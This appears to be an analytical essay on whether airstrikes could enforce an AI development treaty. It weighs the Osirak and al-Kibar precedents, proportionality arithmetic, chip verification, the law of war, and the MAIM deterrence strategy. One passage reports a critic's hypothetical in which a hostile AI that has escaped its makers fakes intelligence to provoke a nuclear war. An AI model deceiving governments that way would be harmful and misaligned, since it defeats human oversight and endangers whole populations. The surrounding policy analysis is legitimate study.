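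However, the Security Council imposed no penalty. President Reagan had approved a plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment," according to the UMD Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid*. The United States suspended delivery of six F-16s to Israel. That November, the United States and Israel cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution that called the raid aggression and asked states to stop arming Israel. It passed with 109 votes in favor and 34 abstentions. In September 1982, American diplomats walked out of the IAEA for several months after its members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

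American politicians came to admire the raid after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, said in 1991 that it had made "our job much easier" in the Gulf War. Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing" in retrospect, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

This praise did not mean accepting Israel's legal argument. Cheney was vice president when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons, and the administration had recently claimed a broad right to strike first. Yet Ruys notes that the administration justified the invasion by citing earlier Security Council resolutions rather than anticipatory self-defense.

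### Whether the raid stopped an Iraqi bomb

Many of the raid's admirers believe that without it, Iraq would have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Yudkowsky considers this quite possible. Kenneth Pollack, a former American national security official, argues that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War to end its nuclear program.

Reiter cites four estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced in a year: 1 kilogram by the CIA, 2 by Iraqi scientists, 4 by France and 8 by Israel. Even the most advanced small bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for one bomb if the CIA was right, but less than eight months if Israel was right. These figures hold only if nobody noticed the production or interfered with it.

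Reiter thinks people would have noticed if Iraq had used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in view of foreign technicians and probably cameras. It would also have used much more fuel than normal research. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

Inspections were less reliable than this suggests. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months after Iranian aircraft damaged the site in 1980, although French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq had also agreed to admit the technicians only until 1989, so it might have waited for them to leave before cheating. The IAEA's failure to find Iraq's secret uranium program before 1991 shows that Israel was right not to trust inspections completely. But Iraq hid that program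 at other sites, and cheating at Osirak would have been much harder.

After the raid, Iraq pursued a bomb far more seriously. In September 1981 Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Jafar eventually ran the program. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, tenfold in both staff and money.

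Iraq also learned to hide its nuclear program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors kept visiting the ruins of Osirak while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities, conceal the heat they gave off, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

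The growth alone does not prove that the raid caused it, because Iraq's long war with Iran gave it another reason to want a bomb. But Saddam's instructions to Jafar came within months of the attack and referred directly to Israel. In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

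*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist." Reiter, however, writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several people familiar with the program accused of exaggerating, so it is hard to be sure whether Israel interrupted a weapons program or provoked one.

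The one good argument left for the raid is that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved slow and difficult. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's most able defender, makes this argument, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the uranium route was harder. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even Israel's estimate, and that inspectors would have stopped Iraq from using it anyway.

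By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that it could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Iraq had not yet learned to make several other parts of a bomb, including the explosive lenses that compress the core. Reiter infers that Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

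Reiter's conclusion is more likely to be right than Yudkowsky's, though we can't test what would have happened without the raid. The raid destroyed a reactor that Iraq would have struggled to use to make a bomb, and it made Saddam more determined to find another way. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. It fell short largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost a war far bigger than the raid, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

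### Other attacks on nuclear programs

The Osirak strike alone can't show whether such strikes usually work. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter them. According to FORRT's record of replications, another team reran the study's code on the same data and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not that past conflict causes attacks.

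Some leaders have worried about condemnation more than this result suggests. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that fear of international condemnation was one reason India never attacked. This worry may not show up in statistics on what governments did, because it only sometimes changes their decisions.

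Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the results of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped damage because the United States did not know they existed.

The peacetime result is weaker than it sounds because it is based on only two countries. Israel bombed Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts no other peacetime strikes since 1941. Both targets had concentrated their nuclear work in one place and depended on foreign help, so their programs were unusually easy to set back. France, for instance, refused to rebuild Osirak. Iran had more sites and its own experts, so Fuhrmann and Kreps expected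 an attack on it to achieve less.

They also found that the attacks that best delayed a nuclear program came well before the danger was imminent, when attacks are hardest to justify under international law. Enforcing an AI treaty by military force would face the same problem. A half-built data center is an easy target, but nobody can yet show that it poses an imminent threat to life.

### The 2007 strike in Syria

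In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria before it had started operating. Syria was a party to the NPT but had kept the reactor secret and was building it with North Korean help. After the strike, Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the Air Force could destroy it easily, but he declined because "bombing a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback." Israel then bombed the reactor itself and gave no public explanation. Fuhrmann writes that few leaders condemned the strike.

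Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) rightly warns against concluding from the muted response to the Al-Kibar strike that governments had come to accept preventive strikes. Israel did not report the strike to the Security Council or claim self-defense, so other states had no legal argument to accept or reject. They may also have been glad to see the reactor gone, or unwilling to defend a government that had hidden it. But the article acknowledges that a secret military reactor in a hostile neighboring country made Israel's case more plausible than it had been in 1981.

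Syria is not known to have started another reactor, so this strike probably worked better than the one on Osirak. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with only a rudimentary program may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel can recover faster, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb to prevent another. This hypothesis is based on very few cases, and it doesn't easily explain Iraq, which had little technology of its own in 1981 and still redoubled its efforts.

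### Comparing a reactor with a data center

The table compares the Osirak raid with a strike under Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty.

| Feature | Osirak, 1981 | Data center under the draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One declared research reactor, not yet running | A large cluster of AI chips, possibly already running |
| Attacker | Israel, a longtime enemy | Any treaty member, alone or with others |
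| Treaty status of the target | Iraq belonged to the NPT, while Israel did not | The target may be a member or a non-member |
| Authorization | None | The treaty permits the strike, but no vote comes first |
| Warning | Israel told American officials of its concerns but did not warn Iraq of the raid | The treaty publishes the rule but requires no warning of a particular strike |
| Civilian harm | A French technician died, among 4 or 11 deaths in all | Staff and neighbors could die; attackers must limit harm "wherever practical" |
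| Rebuilding time | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but neared a bomb by another route within ten years | Depends on access to new chips; copies of a trained model could survive |

Israel's argument for striking before the reactor was running applies poorly to data centers, which contain no radioactive material that bombing could release. The treaty's members could therefore let a training run begin while inspectors or diplomats tried to stop it, as long as the AI was not close to becoming a superintelligence that could copy itself elsewhere. Allowing strikes only after those efforts had failed would be safer than following Israel's example.

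The comparison is better for MIRI on the difficulty of rebuilding. Iraq needed France to rebuild its reactor, and a country without its own chip industry would need chips from a few foreign companies. If the countries where those companies operate had joined the treaty, a violator might wait years for another cluster. However, while bombing a reactor before it starts ensures that it never makes plutonium, bombing a data center would not destroy a model that someone had already copied, or what its engineers had learned about training the next one.

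The violator could also scatter its remaining chips, as Iraq scattered its laboratories. Small sites are harder for intelligence agencies to find, although splitting a training run among them would slow it down. A strike might therefore delay the violator but make its next project harder to detect. The treaty's members would need a plan for using the delay, such as negotiating with the violator or buying up its chips.

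Israel's planners assumed the foreign experts would be away from Osirak on a Sunday, but data centers operate on Sundays too, so the people inside would be harder to spare. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that civilians are in principle protected from attack but can lose that protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. It leaves open whether working at a data center with both civilian and military uses could count as direct participation. Technicians training a commercial AI in peacetime are surely civilians, and the French technician's death at Osirak shows that choosing a quiet day may not be enough to protect them.

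Osirak is most troubling as a precedent for attacks on countries that cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had declared its reactor and accepted inspections, but Israel did not believe the results. Under MIRI's draft, a member could declare its chips and pass every inspection, and another member could still bomb it after deciding that secret intelligence was credible. A government that expected this might see little point in letting inspectors in. The treaty could reduce this fear by banning strikes on inspected sites unless the inspectors reported a violation.

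Past attacks also give reason to doubt that members would enforce the AI treaty evenly. In Fuhrmann's survey, every attack on a country without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although several democracies had pursued the bomb. Countries mostly attacked old enemies. If MIRI is right, superintelligence built by a friendly democracy would be just as deadly, but governments would find it much harder to bomb an ally. A company in Iran would therefore believe the threat, but one in Canada or France might reasonably doubt it.

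### Osirak as a precedent for an AI treaty

In his notes on the TIME essay, Yudkowsky cited Israel's raid as a precedent for striking a country outside the AI treaty, though he admitted such a policy would be extraordinary.

The raid is a poor precedent for enforcing a treaty by military force. Israel was not enforcing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had never joined. Iraq was a member, and the treaty's inspectors objected to the strike. The equivalent under an AI treaty would be a country that refused to join, built its own large cluster, and then bombed a member's inspected data center because it did not trust the inspectors.

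One critic replied to Yudkowsky that the Osirak strike was not a precedent because it was illegal and no treaty had authorized it. Countries had sometimes used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the critic wrote, but never on the basis of "let's sign a treaty to bomb anyone we think has a reactor." The critic thought Israel had been right to attack but objected to making such attacks a treaty rule.

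This reply is correct about the law. Someone can think that one desperate attack was justified without wanting to give every government permission to repeat it. But Yudkowsky could answer that he called his proposal extraordinary and never claimed that the Osirak strike was lawful. He could use the case only to show that a government can bomb a foreign facility to prevent a catastrophe years away without becoming an outcast.

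Leaders of several countries besides Israel have considered striking nuclear facilities. President Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s. A critic who calls every proposal to bomb a dangerous facility extremist would have to say the same of Kennedy, Indira Gandhi, and the American politicians who later praised Begin.

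These examples don't show that the strikes would have been wise. American officials chose not to attack China, which tested a bomb in 1964, and no nuclear war followed. Admiration for the Osirak raid didn't make it lawful either, since the Security Council never withdrew its condemnation. Governments that want to threaten data centers can cite Osirak as evidence that such threats are believable. But they will need better evidence that carrying out the threats would make the world safer, because Iraq responded to the raid by spending far more on a nuclear program that inspectors could no longer see.

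## Proportionality, error and the risk of war

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981 and was already at war with Iran, so Israel could bomb its reactor without much fear of a wider war. But some of the countries that could build a large AI cluster have nuclear weapons. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. Many people who accept governments using force still find this extreme, because a strike meant to save lives could start a war that kills hundreds of millions.

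### Conditions for a justified strike

Philosophers in the just-war tradition try to work out when a war is worth its harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional conditions for going to war, including a just cause and a legitimate authority, but argues that only proportionality and necessity are strictly required. Proportionality requires that the good achieved by force outweigh the harm, compared with doing nothing. Necessity requires that no less harmful option would work as well. For example, a woman may kill a man who is trying to murder her, but not if she could stop him by locking a door.

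Last resort is the necessity condition applied to the decision to start a war. It does not require a government to try every alternative first. If diplomacy would do less harm but is less likely to succeed, the government has to judge whether the harm avoided makes up for the lower chance of success. A war must also meet a condition of likely success. The philosopher Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that a war with no reasonable hope of achieving its aim destroys things to no purpose.

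A strike on a data center could meet the condition of likely success if the target were the world's last large cluster. It probably would not meet that condition if dozens of others were running, or if the owners had already copied a finished model elsewhere.

Whether a strike is a last resort depends mostly on how much time is left. Sanctions or a chip embargo could work against a half-built data center, but not against a project hours from producing a superintelligence.

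Necessity also limits how a government may attack. If destroying an electrical substation would stop the training, the attackers should not bomb a hall full of technicians, unless the substation also powers a hospital.

Proportionality is the hardest condition to apply, because nobody knows beforehand whether the AI would have killed anyone or whether the strike will start a war. The usual solution is to multiply each possible harm by its probability.

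### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are an illustration. On a simple count of lives, a strike is worth its risk if

p × r × L > q × W

Here p is the chance that the project would kill everyone if other countries left it alone, and r is the share of that risk that the strike would remove. L is the number of lives at stake, eight billion. q is the chance that the strike would start a major war, and W is the number of people the war would kill.

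Suppose the strike would remove a tenth of the risk from the project and has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people. The expected number of war deaths is 0.05 × 500 million, or 25 million. If p is the chance that the project would otherwise kill all 8 billion people, the strike saves an average of p × 0.1 × 8 billion lives, or 800 million × p. The two are equal when p is 25/800, about 3 percent. If p is 10 percent, the strike saves 80 million lives on average, against 25 million expected war deaths. If p is 1 percent, it saves only 8 million and does far more harm than good.

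The table shows how high p would have to be under other assumptions, with the deaths in the war still at 500 million.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | 1% chance of war | 5% chance of war | 20% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 31% | No value is high enough |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The share of the risk that a strike removes, r, matters as much as the chance of extinction. Bombing one data center today would leave every competitor running, so r might be 0.001. Even if the project were certain to kill everyone, the strike would save only 8 million lives on average, fewer than the deaths it would cause. Under a worldwide moratorium, with one rogue data center left, r could be close to 1.

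The break-even value of p also depends on how many people the war would kill. Torres asked about a nuclear war that kills billions. If the war killed five billion people, the break-even value in the main example would rise from 3 to 31 percent.

Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ enough to change whether force would be proportionate. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher. Other researchers think the danger is negligible.

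These figures are for AI in general, while p concerns one project. A training run just above the draft's limit, which companies had already passed safely, probably has only a tiny chance of killing everyone. Someone who puts the overall danger at 10 percent, or even 50 percent, could therefore oppose bombing the cluster running it. MIRI could reply that an unpunished violation would encourage others until the moratorium collapsed, so the calculation should include the projects that would follow. That reply is reasonable if the moratorium is about to collapse. But a government could make the same argument about any violation, however small, so it should have to show that others are preparing to follow.

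Much of the disagreement over extremism is therefore about probability. One of the proposal's harshest critics, writing on an online forum in 2023, granted that it might make sense to someone who thought extinction nearly certain, and did not condemn Yudkowsky for arguing for it. The critic opposed it because most of the forum's readers thought the danger much lower. Two people who value human life equally can reach opposite conclusions about the same airstrike if one puts p at 50 percent and the other at 0.1 percent.

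A strike that passes this test can still be unnecessary. Suppose p is 10 percent, and sanctions would remove 8 percent of the risk without any danger of war. On average, sanctions would save 64 million lives, while the strike would save 80 million but cause 25 million deaths, for a net gain of 55 million. The sanctions are better even though they are less likely to stop the project. If the project were a week from completion, sanctions would achieve almost nothing and the strike would be better.

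### Small probabilities and separate judgments

This arithmetic can justify far too much. Suppose a strike carries no risk of war but would kill twelve people working at a data center. With r at 0.1, the strike breaks even when the chance of extinction is about one in 67 million. Nobody can tell that chance from zero, so a government could use the formula to justify bombing almost any computer facility it chose. Counting future generations makes this worse. If doing so raised L from eight billion to eight trillion, the break-even value in the main example would fall from 3 percent to 0.003 percent.

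This objection is decisive against using the formula alone, but it only partly counts against the proposal. Yudkowsky and MIRI think the probability of disaster is high, so their case does not rest on a tiny one, and people take a 10 percent chance of death seriously in any other context. The objection also supports requiring a minimum standard of evidence, so that a government could not make up for a weak case by pointing to the size of the disaster.

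Most people also don't think morality is a matter of adding up lives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers outside the consequentialist tradition would simply compare the totals. Many give more weight to harm a person causes than to harm a person fails to prevent. If each death from the war counted ten times as much as a death from AI, the break-even value would rise to 31 percent. Ten is probably too high, because the attackers would not intend the war, and a government that answered the loss of a building with nuclear weapons would bear most of the blame. But some extra weight is reasonable, since families in a third country would die because of the attackers' choice.

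The calculation also leaves out what the target loses. The forum critic imagined Uganda training an AI to cure a disease that was killing its people, and foreign powers bombing the project under a treaty Uganda had never signed.

Another problem is that Article XII lets each member act on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1 percent, low enough that a strike would do more harm than good, and 20 governments study the evidence independently. Each has a 10 percent chance of overestimating the danger badly enough to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The most alarmed government therefore decides for everyone, even if the other 19 have judged correctly, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

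If a majority had to agree, the chance of a mistaken strike in this example would fall below one in a million. The chance would be higher with real governments, because they share intelligence and can all make the same mistake, but a vote would still reduce it greatly.

### Ultimatums to nuclear powers

The forum critic's main argument was that threats against nuclear powers don't work. In the critic's example, China's president, Xi Jinping, becomes convinced that AI is about to kill everyone and threatens to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1 percent, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and then from others.

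The threat might even increase the danger from AI, because the United States could speed up its research in the hope of finding a defense and move its data centers somewhere safe from bombs. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war. The critic thought a treaty's members would face the same choice if a nuclear power refused to join.

This is a strong argument against a sudden demand from a rival, but it applies less to a treaty. The treaty's members would have accepted the same limits on their own chips, so the target would not be surrendering an advantage to them. The demand would also be fixed in a published text, so one concession would be less likely to lead to another. And if the target's leaders also came to fear superintelligence, they would have their own reason to agree.

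Ultimatums to nuclear powers sometimes succeed. In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and the Soviets agreed within two weeks. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He later estimated the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. If the chance of war were one in three, the break-even value of p in the main example would be about 21 percent. The Cuban case therefore supports threats only when they come with an offer and the danger is very great.

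Yudkowsky replies that a clear and credible threat should make strikes unnecessary. Suppose ten governments would each build a rogue data center if nobody threatened them, and a credible threat deters nine. The treaty's members would then risk war over one data center instead of ten.

This is the best argument for the proposal, and a good reason to judge the policy as a whole instead of only the strike. But it does not settle what to do about the tenth government. Once the threat has failed, the members have to decide whether a strike is worth the risk, and it may not be if that government has nuclear weapons. Other countries can work this out too, and may conclude that the members would never bomb a nuclear power, which would give them another reason to want nuclear weapons.

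The critic also observed that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other options, such as spending trillions of dollars on safety research, cutting off a violator's internet access, or stopping its supply of chips. A country working alone under such pressure would be less likely to build a superintelligence, which lowers p and weakens the case for a strike. The critic mentioned this effect but left out one that strengthens the case. With every other large project shut down, stopping this one would remove more of the remaining danger, which raises r.

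### Finding chips and finding uranium

All these calculations assume that the attackers have found the right building. AI chips are harder to detect than enriched uranium. Defenders of the treaty often compare the two, since a government needs many chips to train a powerful AI and a large quantity of enriched uranium to build a bomb. But according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), enriching uranium or extracting plutonium either gives off detectable emissions or requires large, observable sites. Inspectors have found uranium traces at sites that Iran never declared. Chips are not radioactive and would leave no comparable traces in a warehouse after the owner removed them.

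Permitted work is also harder to tell from forbidden work in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a power reactor needs much less enrichment than a bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a data center offers no such physical evidence, because chips look the same whether they are running a legal chatbot or training an illegal successor. Inspectors would have to monitor the computations themselves.

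Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined which parts of enforcement would fail first if smaller clusters became dangerous. They expect governments to keep control of chips in monitored buildings, because an operator can always cut the power, and of new chips, because only a few factories make them. The weak point is finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably spot a data center, mainly by its cooling equipment, if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones.

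Even large numbers of chips are hard to account for. The research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but could match only 15 percent to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could do much better, since Epoch AI had no secret intelligence and looked only for big facilities.

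A government could try to hide a cluster in several ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might power a secret site without drawing on the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that data centers on the seabed would be extremely difficult to repair, and that it is much easier to hide one in an ordinary industrial building, where trucks and workers come and go without attracting attention.

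Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because nobody can mine them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an analysis by Baker, who thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focused on hardware and prepared early.

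### False alarms and small violations

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate detection method can produce mostly false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Suppose that one of them is secretly training a banned AI, and that intelligence analysts recognize a rogue site 95 percent of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent one 5 percent of the time. They would suspect about 26 sites, of which about 25 would be innocent, so any particular suspect would have only about a 4 percent chance of being guilty.

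If a rogue project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a site with a 4 percent chance of being that project has a 0.4 percent chance of doing so, well below the 3 percent break-even point. An inspection could raise the figure to 10 percent or reduce it to zero, so the treaty's members should almost never bomb a site that inspectors could still visit. A country that refuses inspectors looks guiltier, but it may only be protecting military secrets. Iraq had obstructed inspectors but turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the war that began in 2003 contributed to half a million deaths in eight years, according to a study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

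The encyclopedia concludes from such cases that a preventive war could in principle be a last resort, but that governments nearly always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its side effects. The forum critic also warned that a hostile AI which had already escaped its makers might fake evidence of a hidden cluster in Russia to provoke a nuclear war among the governments trying to contain it.

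Many real violations would be too small to justify bombing. Under the draft treaty, a cluster worth little more than $500,000 would need monitoring, and three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold. They would fit in a closet and take about 16 months to reach the training limit. No defensible value of p for three servers would justify an act of war, so the sensible response is for the local police to seize them, or for other countries to impose sanctions if the police refuse.

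Airstrikes make sense only against clusters big enough to become dangerous quickly, and for now satellites can find clusters of that size. Better algorithms might let a few dozen chips do the same work. Governments would then be looking for a few servers in an ordinary office with neighbors on every side, and bombing would be a poor way to deal with the servers. The threat of airstrikes would stay useful for longer if the treaty's restrictions on research delayed those algorithms.

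### Data centers that serve hospitals and banks

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, possibly by landing nearby. UNIDIR calls the attacks the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still disrupted 11 days later, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Cloud companies spread their services over several separate zones so that one failure won't interrupt them. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the attacks badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once.

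The law of war applies to such attacks whether or not the attacker had a right to start fighting. A military may attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the object is civilian. Iranian state television claimed that the strikes were meant to identify how the data centers supported enemy forces. Just Security replies that an attacker must establish this before attacking. Vincent Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, said in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian, which would make the strikes unlawful. There is no public evidence that any military was using them.

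If an army uses part of a data center, the whole building can become a lawful target. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would. On either view, the attacker must call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

That harm includes indirect effects that the attacker can foresee. Suppose the same building stores a hospital's patient records and a bank's accounts. If patients died because doctors lost the records, those deaths would count. The inconvenience to customers who couldn't check their balances wouldn't count, unless the failure lasted so long that people went hungry. The attacker may have trouble predicting these effects, since outsiders seldom know which services a data center runs. Attackers must also choose a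 less destructive method if it would work, such as a cyberattack that disables only the military's servers.

Under these rules, other countries may not bomb a data center where a company is training a superintelligence to make money. The data center contributes nothing to anyone's military action, so it is a civilian object. The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and preventing accidental human extinction doesn't count as a military advantage. A strike could therefore break the law of war even if a court accepted that it was self-defense. The attackers would have a stronger legal case if a government planned to use the AI as a weapon, because an object's intended future use can make it a military target.

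Scher and colleagues mention that another version of the agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities. They also chose not to require clusters to be far from cities, partly because they expected that governments could shut down a violator's data center without much harm to bystanders. That is plausible if inspectors cut the power, but much less so if aircraft bomb the building. Under the draft, members would keep AI chips apart from most other computers so that inspectors can check them more easily. This would also keep data such as hospital records out of a building that might become a target, but a country outside the treaty would have no duty to comply.

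## Other proposals to strike data centers

In 2023, bombing a data center to stop dangerous AI was such an unfamiliar idea that many people took it as proof of extremism. Since then, a former head of Google has helped write a strategy in which rival governments might attack each other's data centers, a prominent Washington think tank has discussed American strikes on China, and Iran has hit commercial data centers during a war. If extremism only means distance from mainstream opinion, a proposal can stop being extremist as opinion changes.

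### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that built a superintelligence alone might dominate every other country, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. It predicts that rivals, fearing both outcomes, would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and it calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

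The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. But MAIM is closer to the strike Yudkowsky proposed than its name suggests, because a government would act before a rival's AI had hurt anyone.

Under the strategy, a government would escalate in steps, starting by spying on a rival's AI project. It might then secretly sabotage training runs, perhaps with an insider's help, and later launch open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. If all that failed, it might bomb the data centers, although Hendrycks and his coauthors think this would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

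In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney points out that readers have confused two claims in the strategy. One is a prediction that great powers will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. The other is a recommendation that they make the standoff more stable, because it is the safest realistic way to develop superintelligence. To stabilize it, governments would agree on which projects are threatening, explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, allow inspections, and build data centers far from cities.

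Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not propose a worldwide ban. They doubt that countries could verify a moratorium, and they want the United States to compete hard in AI. Under MAIM, countries hold back because they fear sabotage, which other countries can threaten without a treaty.

### Whether the threat would work

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, using the United States as the leader in AI and China as the country that feels threatened. First, China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence, which Delaney considers about 70 percent likely. Second, China would have to carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent). Third, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

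The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. This would not necessarily mean a major war, since the attacks might only be cyberattacks, but it is a large risk for a strategy that is more likely than not to fail.

The first step is doubtful because China's leaders may not see superintelligence coming. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than influential Americans that current methods will lead to it. Even if China's leaders did foresee it, they might trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, because an AI would find it very hard to disable every warhead before China could respond.

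At the second step, China would have trouble deciding when to act, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. An American company could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious reason to strike. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the risk makes Russia more careful.

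That reply shows that a vague threat is better than none, but a clear limit is safer when a mistake could start a war. The draft AI treaty sets a clear limit of 10^24 operations, which may be too low, but a government would know when it had crossed it.

Another critic of MAIM doubted that the threat was credible. North Korea gambled that nobody would go to war to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and it was right. Governments have rarely launched preventive strikes even when strategists could make a good case for them, and the danger from an AI project would be much more speculative. The critic also thought that sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, which would help little unless governments had a plan for using that time.

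Delaney's third step is uncertain for a similar reason. The United States might answer an attack by moving its AI projects underground or spreading them over many sites. This would be slow and expensive, and China might catch up in the meantime. China could make it easier for American leaders to back down by agreeing to limit its own AI. That agreement would look a lot like the start of an AI treaty, and both sides would need a way to verify it.

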